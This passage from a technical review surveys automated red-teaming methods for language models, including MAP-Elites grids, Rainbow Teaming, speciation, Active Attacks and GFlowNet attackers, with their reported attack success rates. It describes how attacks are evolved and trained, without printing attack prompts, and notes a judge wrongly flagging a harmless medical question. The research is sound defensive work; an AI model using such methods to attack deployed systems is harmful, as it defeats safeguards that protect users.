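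The right rate also depends on the size of the grid. With fewer cells, each cell receives more candidates, so its bar rises faster. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suspect that CMA-ME does poorly on coarse grids because its objective changes faster than the search can adapt. They convert a rate α₁ for one grid to a rate α₂ for another with α₂ = 1 − (1 − α₁)^r, where r is the number of cells in the second grid divided by the number in the first. A rate of 0.01 on their grid corresponds to about 0.0001 on the 10 × 10 grid typical of red teaming.

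A small grid would make this changing reward easier to learn from than a distance reward. An attacker's improvement depends only on its score, its cell and the score to beat in that cell, so with 100 cells the attacker would need to see only a list of 100 scores. The k-nearest-neighbour reward can't be summarised this briefly.

### Red teaming by mutating prompts

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) brought MAP-Elites to red teaming. Its grid has ten types of harm and ten attack styles. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, with no further training, mutates the prompts. The program gives it a stored prompt and a destination cell, favoring cells where attacks are still weak. The model rewrites the prompt for the new type of harm and then for the new style.

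The judge compares the target's answers to the new prompt and the stored one instead of giving numerical scores, and the program keeps whichever prompt drew the more unsafe answer. Samvelyan and colleagues chose comparisons partly because once an attack gets the maximum score on a fixed scale, the program can't detect a better one.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% succeeded against two less robust models. Two simpler versions did worse, one that wrote each prompt from scratch and one that mutated prompts only within their own cells. Moving attacks between cells therefore seems to help.

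*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps many prompts in each cell. Its mutator, also untrained, writes 20 candidates per iteration, and the program stores every one that passes a similarity filter and that the judge rates as unsafe with a probability above 0.6. Because this threshold is fixed, a cell can keep filling with attacks no better than those already in it.

After 1,000 iterations against Ministral-8B, RainbowPlus had collected about 10,400 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. On one set of starting prompts, the best prompt in each cell succeeded 95.6% of the time with RainbowPlus and 54.4% with Rainbow Teaming. Dang and colleagues report similar diversity for the two methods, but they used a version of RainbowPlus that keeps only one prompt per cell, so the figure doesn't measure how much the 10,400 prompts differ from one another.

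*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) evolves strategies instead of text. Each attack combines a strategy, such as a hypothetical scenario, with a way of encoding the request, and a program builds the prompt from templates. The grid has six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of length, or 216 cells. The search filled 36 cells, which is also the number of strategy and encoding pairs, and stopped filling new ones after about 20 of its 30 generations. Since every prompt carried the same placeholder request, length may have depended mostly on the pair, which would leave most cells impossible to fill.

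The targets were older models. The best attacks scored 0.8 against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave ambiguous answers to every strategy, so every strategy scored 0.4 and no mutation looked better than its parent. CMA-MAE's slowly rising acceptance threshold gives the search a signal when scores are flat like this, but Mitra's search had no such signal. The flatness may also come from the judge, which looks for refusal phrases and gives all ambiguous answers the same score.

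### Species instead of cells

Speciation can also keep different kinds of attack apart, without naming the kinds in advance. The program groups similar prompts into species and usually chooses parents from within a species, so that one successful species doesn't supply all the offspring. A prompt keeps its score, but the boundaries between species can shift as new prompts arrive.

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) compares two measures of similarity and two rules for grouping prompts into species. One measure uses embeddings, and the other uses a model that predicts whether one text implies another. The leader rule admits a prompt to a species if it is close to that species' highest-scoring member. The chain rule links neighbouring prompts, so two very different prompts can share a species if a series of intermediate prompts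 connects them.

They ran each combination ten times with 2,000 evaluations per run, along with a version that had no species. An untrained Llama 3.1-8B wrote the prompts, and the same model was the target. The table gives medians at the end of the runs.

| Similarity measure | Grouping rule | Number of species | Average score of top 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Leader | 89 | 0.69 |
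| Embeddings | Chain | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication | Leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication | Chain | 2 | 0.80 |
| None | None | – | 0.60 |

The runs varied too much to show that the chain rule is better than the leader rule. The top 50 prompts also became less diverse during the search under every version, so speciation did not prevent this loss of diversity.

The number of species was a poor measure of variety or success. With the implication measure and the chain rule, nearly all grouped prompts ended up in one species, but the top scores were as high as in any other version. Many of that version's highest-scoring prompts were variants of a few starting prompts. With embeddings and the chain rule, 21 species across all ten runs had a best prompt that scored above 0.9, and these species covered 20 different starting topics. The similarity measure therefore matters as much for speciation as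 for a distance reward.

### Training attackers to fill a grid

The systems above only mutate prompts, whereas *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) trains four copies of GPT-2 as attackers. Its grid combines 14 types of harm with 11 attack styles, making 154 cells. The program divides the styles among the attackers, then repeatedly tells each one which type of harm to target and which style to use. Every 400 steps, it reassigns the styles according to what each attacker writes most often.

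The reward for an attack x, when the program has asked for harm c and style s, is the average over the target's answers y of

p(c | x, y) · p(s | x) · r(x, y)

The first two factors are the probabilities that judges assign to the requested harm and style, and r is the toxicity score. For an attack with a toxicity of 0.9 and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36.

This reward is stationary as long as the target and judges stay fixed. Variety comes from the changing requests, and the reward doesn't discourage an attacker from repeating one prompt whenever it receives the same request. The grid also organises the replay buffer, which keeps the most toxic attacks for each cell so that one successful kind of attack can't displace the others.

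Wang and colleagues sorted each method's prompts into the grid and kept the most toxic one in each cell. In the table, the first number is the sum of those toxicity scores, out of a possible 154, and the second is the percentage of cells filled. Both are averages over five runs. Ruby Teaming is a variant of Rainbow Teaming with a memory of earlier attacks. The GFlowNet method trains an attacker to write prompts with probabilities proportional to their rewards.

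| Method | Trains an attacker | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | No | 32.1; 40% | 53.2; 66% | 60.0; 46% |
| Ruby Teaming | No | 45.5; 58% | 74.8; 82% | 64.6; 54% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | Yes | 64.2; 58% | 63.9; 58% | 81.2; 68% |
| GFlowNet training | Yes | 80.2; 74% | 77.0; 75% | 101.3; 80% |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | Yes | 102.2; 96% | 93.9; 98% | 130.2; 98% |

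The advantage of Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming over GFlowNet training comes almost entirely from filling more cells. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average toxicity per filled cell is about 0.69 for Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming and 0.70 for GFlowNet training. On Gemma-2-9B, the averages are about 0.62 and 0.67. The ranking held when a different model relabelled the attack styles, so it doesn't depend on one model's labels.

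The comparison is less fair to the methods that don't train an attacker. Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming started from a raw set of prompts, while the trained attackers first learned from an improved set. On Llama-3.1-8B, the raw set had a total toxicity of 6.6, compared with 29.6 for the improved one. On Gemma-2-9B, Ruby Teaming still filled more cells than GFlowNet training.

### What a grid can and cannot measure

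A tester can see from a grid's empty or low-scoring cells which combinations of harm and style to try next, whereas a mean cosine distance of 0.4 can't be used to identify what is missing. But a filled cell doesn't mean that the target failed. In *Manifold of Failure*, MAP-Elites filled 72% of the cells against GPT-5-Mini without finding any attack that counted as a failure.

The grid separates attacks only by the descriptors its designers chose. If two unrelated tricks both count as role play about fraud, MAP-Elites keeps the higher-scoring one and discards the other. A distance reward could detect that they differ without a predefined category for either. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), which uses a 5 × 5 grid to find flaws in models that grade reasoning, warns that filling such a grid measures coverage only of the chosen descriptors, not of all possible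 failures.

A grid can still contain working attacks after a search has filled every category. Samvelyan and colleagues retrained Llama 2-chat 7B on prompts from 12 archives, which cut the success rate of prompts in three other archives from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran Rainbow Teaming again on the retrained model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded. The successful prompts fell in the same 100 categories, but training on the earlier archives hadn't taught the model to refuse them.

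A grid can also exaggerate variety, because one prompt with small changes may fill several cells. Rainbow Teaming tries to prevent this by rejecting new prompts that share too much wording with their parents. Removing this filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised Self-BLEU from 0.42 to 0.79. Rainbow Teaming files each prompt under the mutator's target cell without checking that the prompt belongs there. Wang and colleagues do check, but the accuracy of their cells depends on the models that assign the labels.

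Coverage figures from different grids aren't comparable. Wang and colleagues filled 96% of 154 cells and *Manifold of Failure* reports filling 63% of 625, but the two grids divide attacks by different features.

### Comparisons at equal budgets

No published study appears to have compared a grid with a distance-to-archive reward in red teaming at equal query budgets. Hong et al. and Zhao et al. compared their distance rewards with other trained attackers and with untrained prompting, but not with a grid. Wang et al. gave the trained attackers equal numbers of evaluations and training steps, but none of them earned a reward for distance from an archive. They left out the curiosity-driven method because GFlowNet training had produced more diverse attacks in earlier work.

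*Manifold of Failure* gives each method the same budget of 15,000 queries, but none of the methods trains an attacker. Its grid divides prompts by how indirect they are and how much authority they claim. The closest competitor was PAIR, in which an untrained language model revises a prompt based on the target's answers.

| Target | MAP-Elites: cells filled | PAIR: cells filled | MAP-Elites: cells with failures | PAIR: cells with failures |
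|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63.0% | 61.4% | 370 | 291 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.3% | 63.2% | 146 | 73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 72.3% | 58.6% | 0 | 0 |

MAP-Elites found failures in more cells than PAIR against both vulnerable models, even though PAIR filled far more cells against GPT-OSS-20B. A tester who looked only at coverage would have chosen the wrong method for GPT-OSS-20B.

The closest comparison between a quality-diversity algorithm and a distance reward comes from outside red teaming. Mouret and Clune ran MAP-Elites and a form of novelty search 20 times each on the neural-network task, with the same number of evaluations. The novelty search rewarded solutions for their distance from their 15 nearest neighbours and for outperforming those neighbours. MAP-Elites did significantly better on all four measures, including the best single solution found. But the other three measures were calculated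 over the cells of a grid, which MAP-Elites is designed to fill, and Mouret and Clune describe their data as preliminary.

A fair test in red teaming would give both methods the same number of responses from the target and the same judge, and would separately report the compute used to run the mutator or train the attacker. It would also need a measure that neither method optimises, because grid coverage favours MAP-Elites and embedding distance favours a distance reward. One option is to retrain a copy of the target on each method's attacks and measure how well each copy resists attacks from a third source.

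## Changing the target model or sampling in proportion to reward

A program can also get varied attacks without rewarding distance from an archive. It can retrain the target to refuse the attacks found so far, so that repeating them earns almost no reward. Or it can train the attacker to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward, so that the attacker still writes attacks other than the best one.

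### Retraining the target between rounds

*Active Attacks*, a 2025 paper that appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, takes the first approach. Training has five rounds of 1,000 steps, and each of the first four works as follows:

1. The attacker writes prompts, the target answers them, and the judge scores the answers.
2. The program adds every attack that scores above a threshold to a permanent collection.
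3. At the end of the round, the target writes a refusal to each collected attack, following an instruction to refuse. The program then trains the target on these attacks and refusals.
4. The program resets the attacker to its starting weights and empties its replay buffer.

After the fifth round, the program trains a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate the attacks collected in all the rounds.

Retraining the target makes the rewards stored in the replay buffer out of date, so the buffer must be discarded. Resetting the attacker stops it from returning to the same kinds of attack and avoids waiting for a narrowed policy to slowly recover.

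### How past attacks affect the reward

With an archive, a repeated attack loses its novelty reward but keeps its score from the judge. Retraining the target to refuse that attack lowers the judge's score. Suppose attacks in family A score 0.9 and attacks in family B score 0.6, and the attacker spends the first round on A. If the retrained target refuses nearly all of family A, B becomes the better choice in the second round, even without a novelty reward.

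The reward therefore changes only between rounds, because the target and judge stay fixed within each one. This makes the reward easier to learn from. But nothing in the target's behaviour discourages repetition until the next retraining, so the attacker can narrow to a few kinds of attack within a round, and the variety comes from combining attacks across rounds.

Failed attacks have no lasting effect on the reward, so near misses aren't penalized as they are with an archive of all attacks. A reworded attack that gets past the retrained target also earns its full reward, however closely it resembles the original. When the reward falls, the developer has repaired a failure, whereas an archive lowers the reward without making the target any less vulnerable.

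The judge's mistakes do more harm here, because a false success trains the target to refuse a harmless question. One published success is an ordinary question about treating tetanus, which the judge classed as specialised advice. *Active Attacks* reports that the retrained target did about as well as the original on six general benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, so they might not show whether a model had started refusing harmless medical questions.

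### Testing the retrained targets

The experiments use an attacker with 1.5 billion parameters and four targets with 1.5 to 7 billion. *Active Attacks* compares six methods and gives those that use reinforcement learning the same number of scored attempts. For each method, it retrains a copy of the target on 1,024 attacks, then tests that copy against attacks from all six methods. The table shows the percentage of attacks resisted, averaged over the four targets with three seeds each. The last two columns show resistance to the two strongest sets of attacks.

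| Source of the attacks used for retraining | All six sets | GFlowNet attacks | GFlowNet attacks with retrained targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 39.6 | 3.5 | 11.3 |
| Prompting with examples | 52.3 | 19.0 | 17.3 |
| Imitating known attacks | 55.8 | 25.6 | 23.3 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 81.5 | 62.9 | 45.0 |
| Curiosity-driven | 82.9 | 60.8 | 51.5 |
| GFlowNet | 91.0 | 97.9 | 71.9 |
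| GFlowNet with retrained targets | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.6 |

The averages over all six sets overstate every method's performance, because the original targets already resisted 98% of the attacks from the two simplest methods. Without those two sets, the averages are 74.7% for the curiosity-driven method, 86.7% for the GFlowNet and 99.7% for the GFlowNet with retrained targets.

The paper's headline result is a gain of more than 400 times over the ordinary GFlowNet. This figure comes from the smallest target, where 31.28% of the new method's attacks succeeded after the target was retrained on GFlowNet attacks, but only 0.07% of GFlowNet attacks succeeded after it was retrained on the new method's attacks. The ratio is unreliable because 0.07% of 1,024 attacks is less than one attack. On the other three targets, the ratios are about 40, about 120, and infinite, the last because no GFlowNet attack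 succeeded. The difference in success rates is steadier, at about 24 to 31 percentage points across the four targets.

Retraining the target added 1 hour 18 minutes to a run of 22 hours 34 minutes, or about 6%. *Active Attacks* also used attacks found on the smallest target to retrain nine other models with up to 70 billion parameters, and each then resisted at least 97% of the test attacks. Models retrained on ordinary GFlowNet attacks resisted between 56% and 99.7%.

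*Active Attacks* measures variety by sorting prompts into 11 categories of harm, plus one for harmless prompts, and calculating how often two prompts fall into different categories. Variety increased over the first five rounds and then levelled off. In the published examples for the smallest target model, the attacks from *Active Attacks* cover six categories, while those from each of the other trained attackers fall into one.

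The gain was smaller in a test with a second judge. The mean cosine distance rose from 0.47 to 0.53, and the success rate rose from 82% to 87%. However, the new success rate and its error, 87.35 ± 0.15, are identical to those reported for the original judge, so one of the two results may be a copying error.

Adding the cycle to plain reinforcement learning and to the curiosity-driven method also produced stronger attackers, so the benefit does not depend on GFlowNets. The main experiments do not separate the effect of retraining the target from that of restarting the attacker. A comparison with five fresh attackers against an unchanged target would help distinguish the two.

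### Learning to refuse only the wording

A retrained target may learn to refuse the wording of the collected attacks instead of the underlying request. If most of the attacks open with the same phrase, and the target learns to refuse anything that starts that way, the attacker could change the opening and earn the full reward again. Each round would then find new attacks, but they might all exploit the same weakness.

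The table gives some evidence that retraining has narrow benefits. Targets retrained on GFlowNet attacks resisted 98% of new attacks from the same method, but only 72% of those from the GFlowNet with retrained targets. Similarly, Samvelyan and colleagues' second search found successful attacks on a retrained Llama 2 in categories that the training had already covered.

The 99.6% in the last row does not rule this out either, because the same attacker produced both the training and test attacks. A stronger test would train a new attacker from scratch against the final target, preferably with a different method. A novelty reward could also help within a round, because it would penalise an attacker for changing only the opening.

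### Training both models together

Some systems train the attacker and the target at the same time instead of in separate rounds. In *GPT-Red*, one attacker trains against several defending models. The attacker's success rate dips when the defenders learn to block a strategy, then recovers as the attacker finds another. Training against several defenders produced more varied attacks than training against one.

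The evidence on whether this prevents narrowing is mixed. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that an attacker trained alongside its target produced significantly more varied attacks than one trained alone. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that training both together tended to make attacks less varied, and Tava's attackers narrowed while the target was also learning. One possible explanation is that training both prevents narrowing only when the target learns to block a favoured kind of attack faster than the attacker can find new versions of it.

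### Scores that depend on the opponent

When both models change, a success rate no longer measures the attacker alone. An attacker that succeeds 60% of the time in two successive rounds may have improved just enough to keep up with a stronger target. It could also have improved even if its success rate fell to 40%.

*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in simple games between small neural networks. The algorithm uses a form of MAP-Elites to evolve varied strategies for one side against a fixed set of opponents. It then selects 50 of those strategies as the new fixed opponents and evolves the other side against them.

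The original algorithm chose opponents whose behaviour looked different. Anne and colleagues propose playing each candidate against the previous opponents, ranking those opponents by how well they do against it, and counting two candidates as different if they produce different rankings. In red teaming, this would mean treating two attacks as different when they succeed against different targets, even if their wording is similar.

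They ran each version 20 times per game, then played all the final strategies against one another in a tournament. In a game where a cat chases a more agile mouse, the best cat beat a median of 56.7% of mice across runs under the ranking rule, 42.0% under the original rule, and 39.5% when the algorithm chose opponents at random.

Anne and colleagues also measured whether a set of strategies included a good one against every opponent. They took the set's best score against each opponent, then reported the lowest of those scores. A value above 0.5 means that for each opponent, the set contains a strategy that beats it. The cats scored 0.81 under the ranking rule and 0.47 under the original rule.

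A win rate depends on which opponents take part. Suppose an attacker beats 9 of 10 weak targets and 1 of 10 strong ones, for a win rate of 50%. If the tournament had 30 weak targets instead of 10 and the same attacker beat 27 of them, its win rate would rise to 70%. Anne and colleagues also compute Elo scores, which are used in chess and give more credit for beating strong opponents.

The way finalists are chosen also affects the results. When Anne and colleagues chose finalists differently from the same runs, the cats from one version rose from 0.60 to 0.71 on the measure of good answers, without any further evolution. The ranking rule still did best on most measures.

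A tester can apply the same idea by saving versions of the attacker and target throughout training and testing each attacker against each target. Tava does part of this by testing every attacker on the original target. Full tournaments take a lot of computation, though. In each game, Anne and colleagues tested 4,000 strategies against 4,000 others, which required 16 million matches.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

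A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each output x with a probability proportional to its reward R(x):

π(x) = R(x)/Z, where Z = Σ R(x′)

The sum Z covers all possible outputs. Suppose the attacker can write only two attacks, one from family A with a reward of 0.9 and one from family B with a reward of 0.6. Z is then 1.5, so A gets 60% of the probability and B gets 40%. Pure maximisation would choose only A. If the attacker samples 16 attacks in proportion to reward, the group would contain none from B about 3 times in 10,000.

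Each attack gets its own share, so families with more attacks get a larger total. If A has nine wordings and B still has one, B's share falls from 40% to 7%. Failed attacks also take up probability. If the attacker can write one attack from A, one from B, and 1,000 failing prompts with a reward of 0.01 each, the failing prompts have a combined reward of 10. The program can reduce the share of failures by raising every reward to a power greater than 1.

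| Power applied to the rewards | Family A | Family B | Failing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 5.2% | 87.0% |
| 2 | 63.8% | 28.3% | 7.9% |
| 10 | 98.3% | 1.7% | Almost 0% |

A low power wastes most attempts, and a high one brings back the narrowing that the method is meant to prevent.

In practice, the reward also includes the prompt's probability under the reference model, to keep attacks readable. *Active Attacks* uses R(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(S(x)/β), where S is the judge's average score and β is 0.1. If the reference model writes A and B equally often, their scores of 0.9 and 0.6 produce a split of about 95 to 5, rather than the 60 to 40 that sampling in proportion to the scores alone would give. Sampling in proportion to R gives the same distribution that maximises the basic reinforcement learning objective with a drift penalty, but the attacker learns it in a different way.

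GFlowNet attackers usually learn by minimising a loss called trajectory balance:

L(x) = (log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²

The program cannot add up the rewards of every possible prompt, so it learns an estimate of Z along with the policy. In the two-attack example, suppose the attacker writes A 90% of the time and the estimate of Z is correct. The value in brackets is +0.41 for A and −1.39 for B, so the update makes A less likely and B more likely. Both values are zero when the attacker writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time.

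This loss also works on attacks from a replay buffer, so the attacker can keep learning from a rare successful attack long after generating it. The stored rewards remain valid, apart from sampling noise, as long as the target model doesn't change.

### The first GFlowNet attackers

*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* introduced GFlowNets to red teaming in 2024, with GPT-2 as the main attacker. The GFlowNet did well against GPT-2 and Dolly, but its success rate dropped sharply against models with safety training, where successful attacks were rarer.

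A second stage fixed much of this by training a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate the attacks that had passed thresholds for toxicity and natural wording. Against Gemma-2b-it, the success rate rose from 12% to 85%. Plain reinforcement learning reached 98% by writing almost the same prompt every time, and the curiosity-driven attacker never succeeded.

After this second stage, the attacker no longer samples in proportion to reward, because every attack above the thresholds counts equally in training. The GFlowNet's main role is to collect varied examples for that training. Against Llama 2, it collected 9,021 usable attacks in about 42 hours, and the second stage took another two hours. The curiosity-driven attacker found no usable attacks in more than four days, so there were no examples to train a second stage on.

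That failure is not typical of novelty rewards. In *Active Attacks*, which used a newer attacker, curiosity-driven attacks succeeded 82% of the time on average against the original targets.

In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-stage method on newer models, using Qwen3-1.7B to attack Gemma3-4B. The success rate rose from 8% after imitation of known attacks to 79% after both stages, and mean similarity fell from 0.62 to 0.54. They still consider the attacks too similar to one another.

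### Making GFlowNet training stable

Kwon and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with earlier GFlowNets to the estimate of Z. If the estimate in the two-attack example were 0.15 instead of 1.5, the values in brackets would become −1.90 for A and −3.69 for B, and the update would push the probability of both upward, although A is already too common. As with a stale value estimate, such errors would cancel over enough fresh samples, but Kwon and colleagues' batches contain only 12 attacks, four of them from the replay buffer.

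Their method, Stable-GFlowNet, makes three changes:

- It compares pairs of attacks, using the loss (log(π(x₁)/π(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂)))², in which Z cancels out.
- It ignores pairs with similar rewards, because random variation in the answers or scores could explain the difference.
- It gives almost no reward to an attack whose seven least likely tokens have too low an average log-probability under the reference model. This excludes gibberish without favouring the prompts that the reference model already writes often.

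Kwon and colleagues prove that the pairwise loss has the same best policy as trajectory balance if every reward is positive and the attacker gives every prompt some probability. Ignoring pairs with similar rewards preserves this result if chains of other comparisons still connect all the attacks. The program would never compare A and B directly under their threshold of 0.5 on the difference in log rewards, because log(0.9/0.6) is only 0.41. It could still balance them by comparing each with a third attack whose reward is 0.1.

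The table separates the effects of these changes. A unique attack is one cluster of similar successful attacks among 1,024 attempts.

| Version | Unique attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learned Z, reward multiplied by reference probability | 14 | Not reported |
| Learned Z, new gibberish rule | 67 | 85.8% |
| Batch average in place of Z | 106 | 91.4% |
| Pairwise comparison | 108 | 82.9% |
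| Pairwise comparison, ignoring similar pairs | 121 | 92.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from the gibberish rule and from removing Z. Comparing pairs is no better than using the batch average, as Kwon and colleagues acknowledge, but it lets the method ignore similar pairs. The new method takes about as long to train as the old one.

In the main comparison, the curiosity-driven attacker found 4 unique attacks at a success rate of 37%, while Stable-GFlowNet found 134. After retraining on ordinary GFlowNet attacks, the target still failed on 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks. When it was retrained on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks instead, it failed on 0.03% of the ordinary GFlowNet attacks. Kwon and colleagues did not compare their method with *Active Attacks*, although a program could use both.

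### Attacks the sampler never tries

Sampling in proportion to reward does not by itself lead an attacker to kinds of attack it has never tried. The proofs assume that every prompt has some probability, but that probability can be so small that the attacker may never write the prompt. If the attacker writes family B once in a million attempts, a run of 640,000 attempts has a 53% chance of never including it. The loss on the attacks it writes can be close to zero during the whole run.

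*Avoid What You Know* (2026) describes this problem for GFlowNets in general. Once the policy has nearly collapsed onto some high-reward outputs, mixing in a few random choices may not help, because random choices are also very unlikely to reach the other high-reward outputs. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) adds that sampling concentrates on outputs that are easy to reach, which lowers the loss on those outputs and reinforces the choices that lead to them.

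Several remedies bring back an explicit incentive to explore. *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers* (2024) trains a second GFlowNet to find outputs on which the first has a high loss, giving extra weight to high-reward outputs. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) describes earlier methods that add novelty rewards to the main GFlowNet or to a helper that explores for it.

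*Boosted GFlowNets* instead trains in stages, each on the reward that earlier stages have not yet covered. These stages resemble the rounds in *Active Attacks*, but they adjust the reward by calculation, whereas *Active Attacks* retrains the target model that the reward comes from. The method improved coverage on synthetic benchmarks and in the design of antimicrobial peptides. A tester could use it for red teaming without retraining the target, but would not find out whether the target can learn to refuse the attacks.
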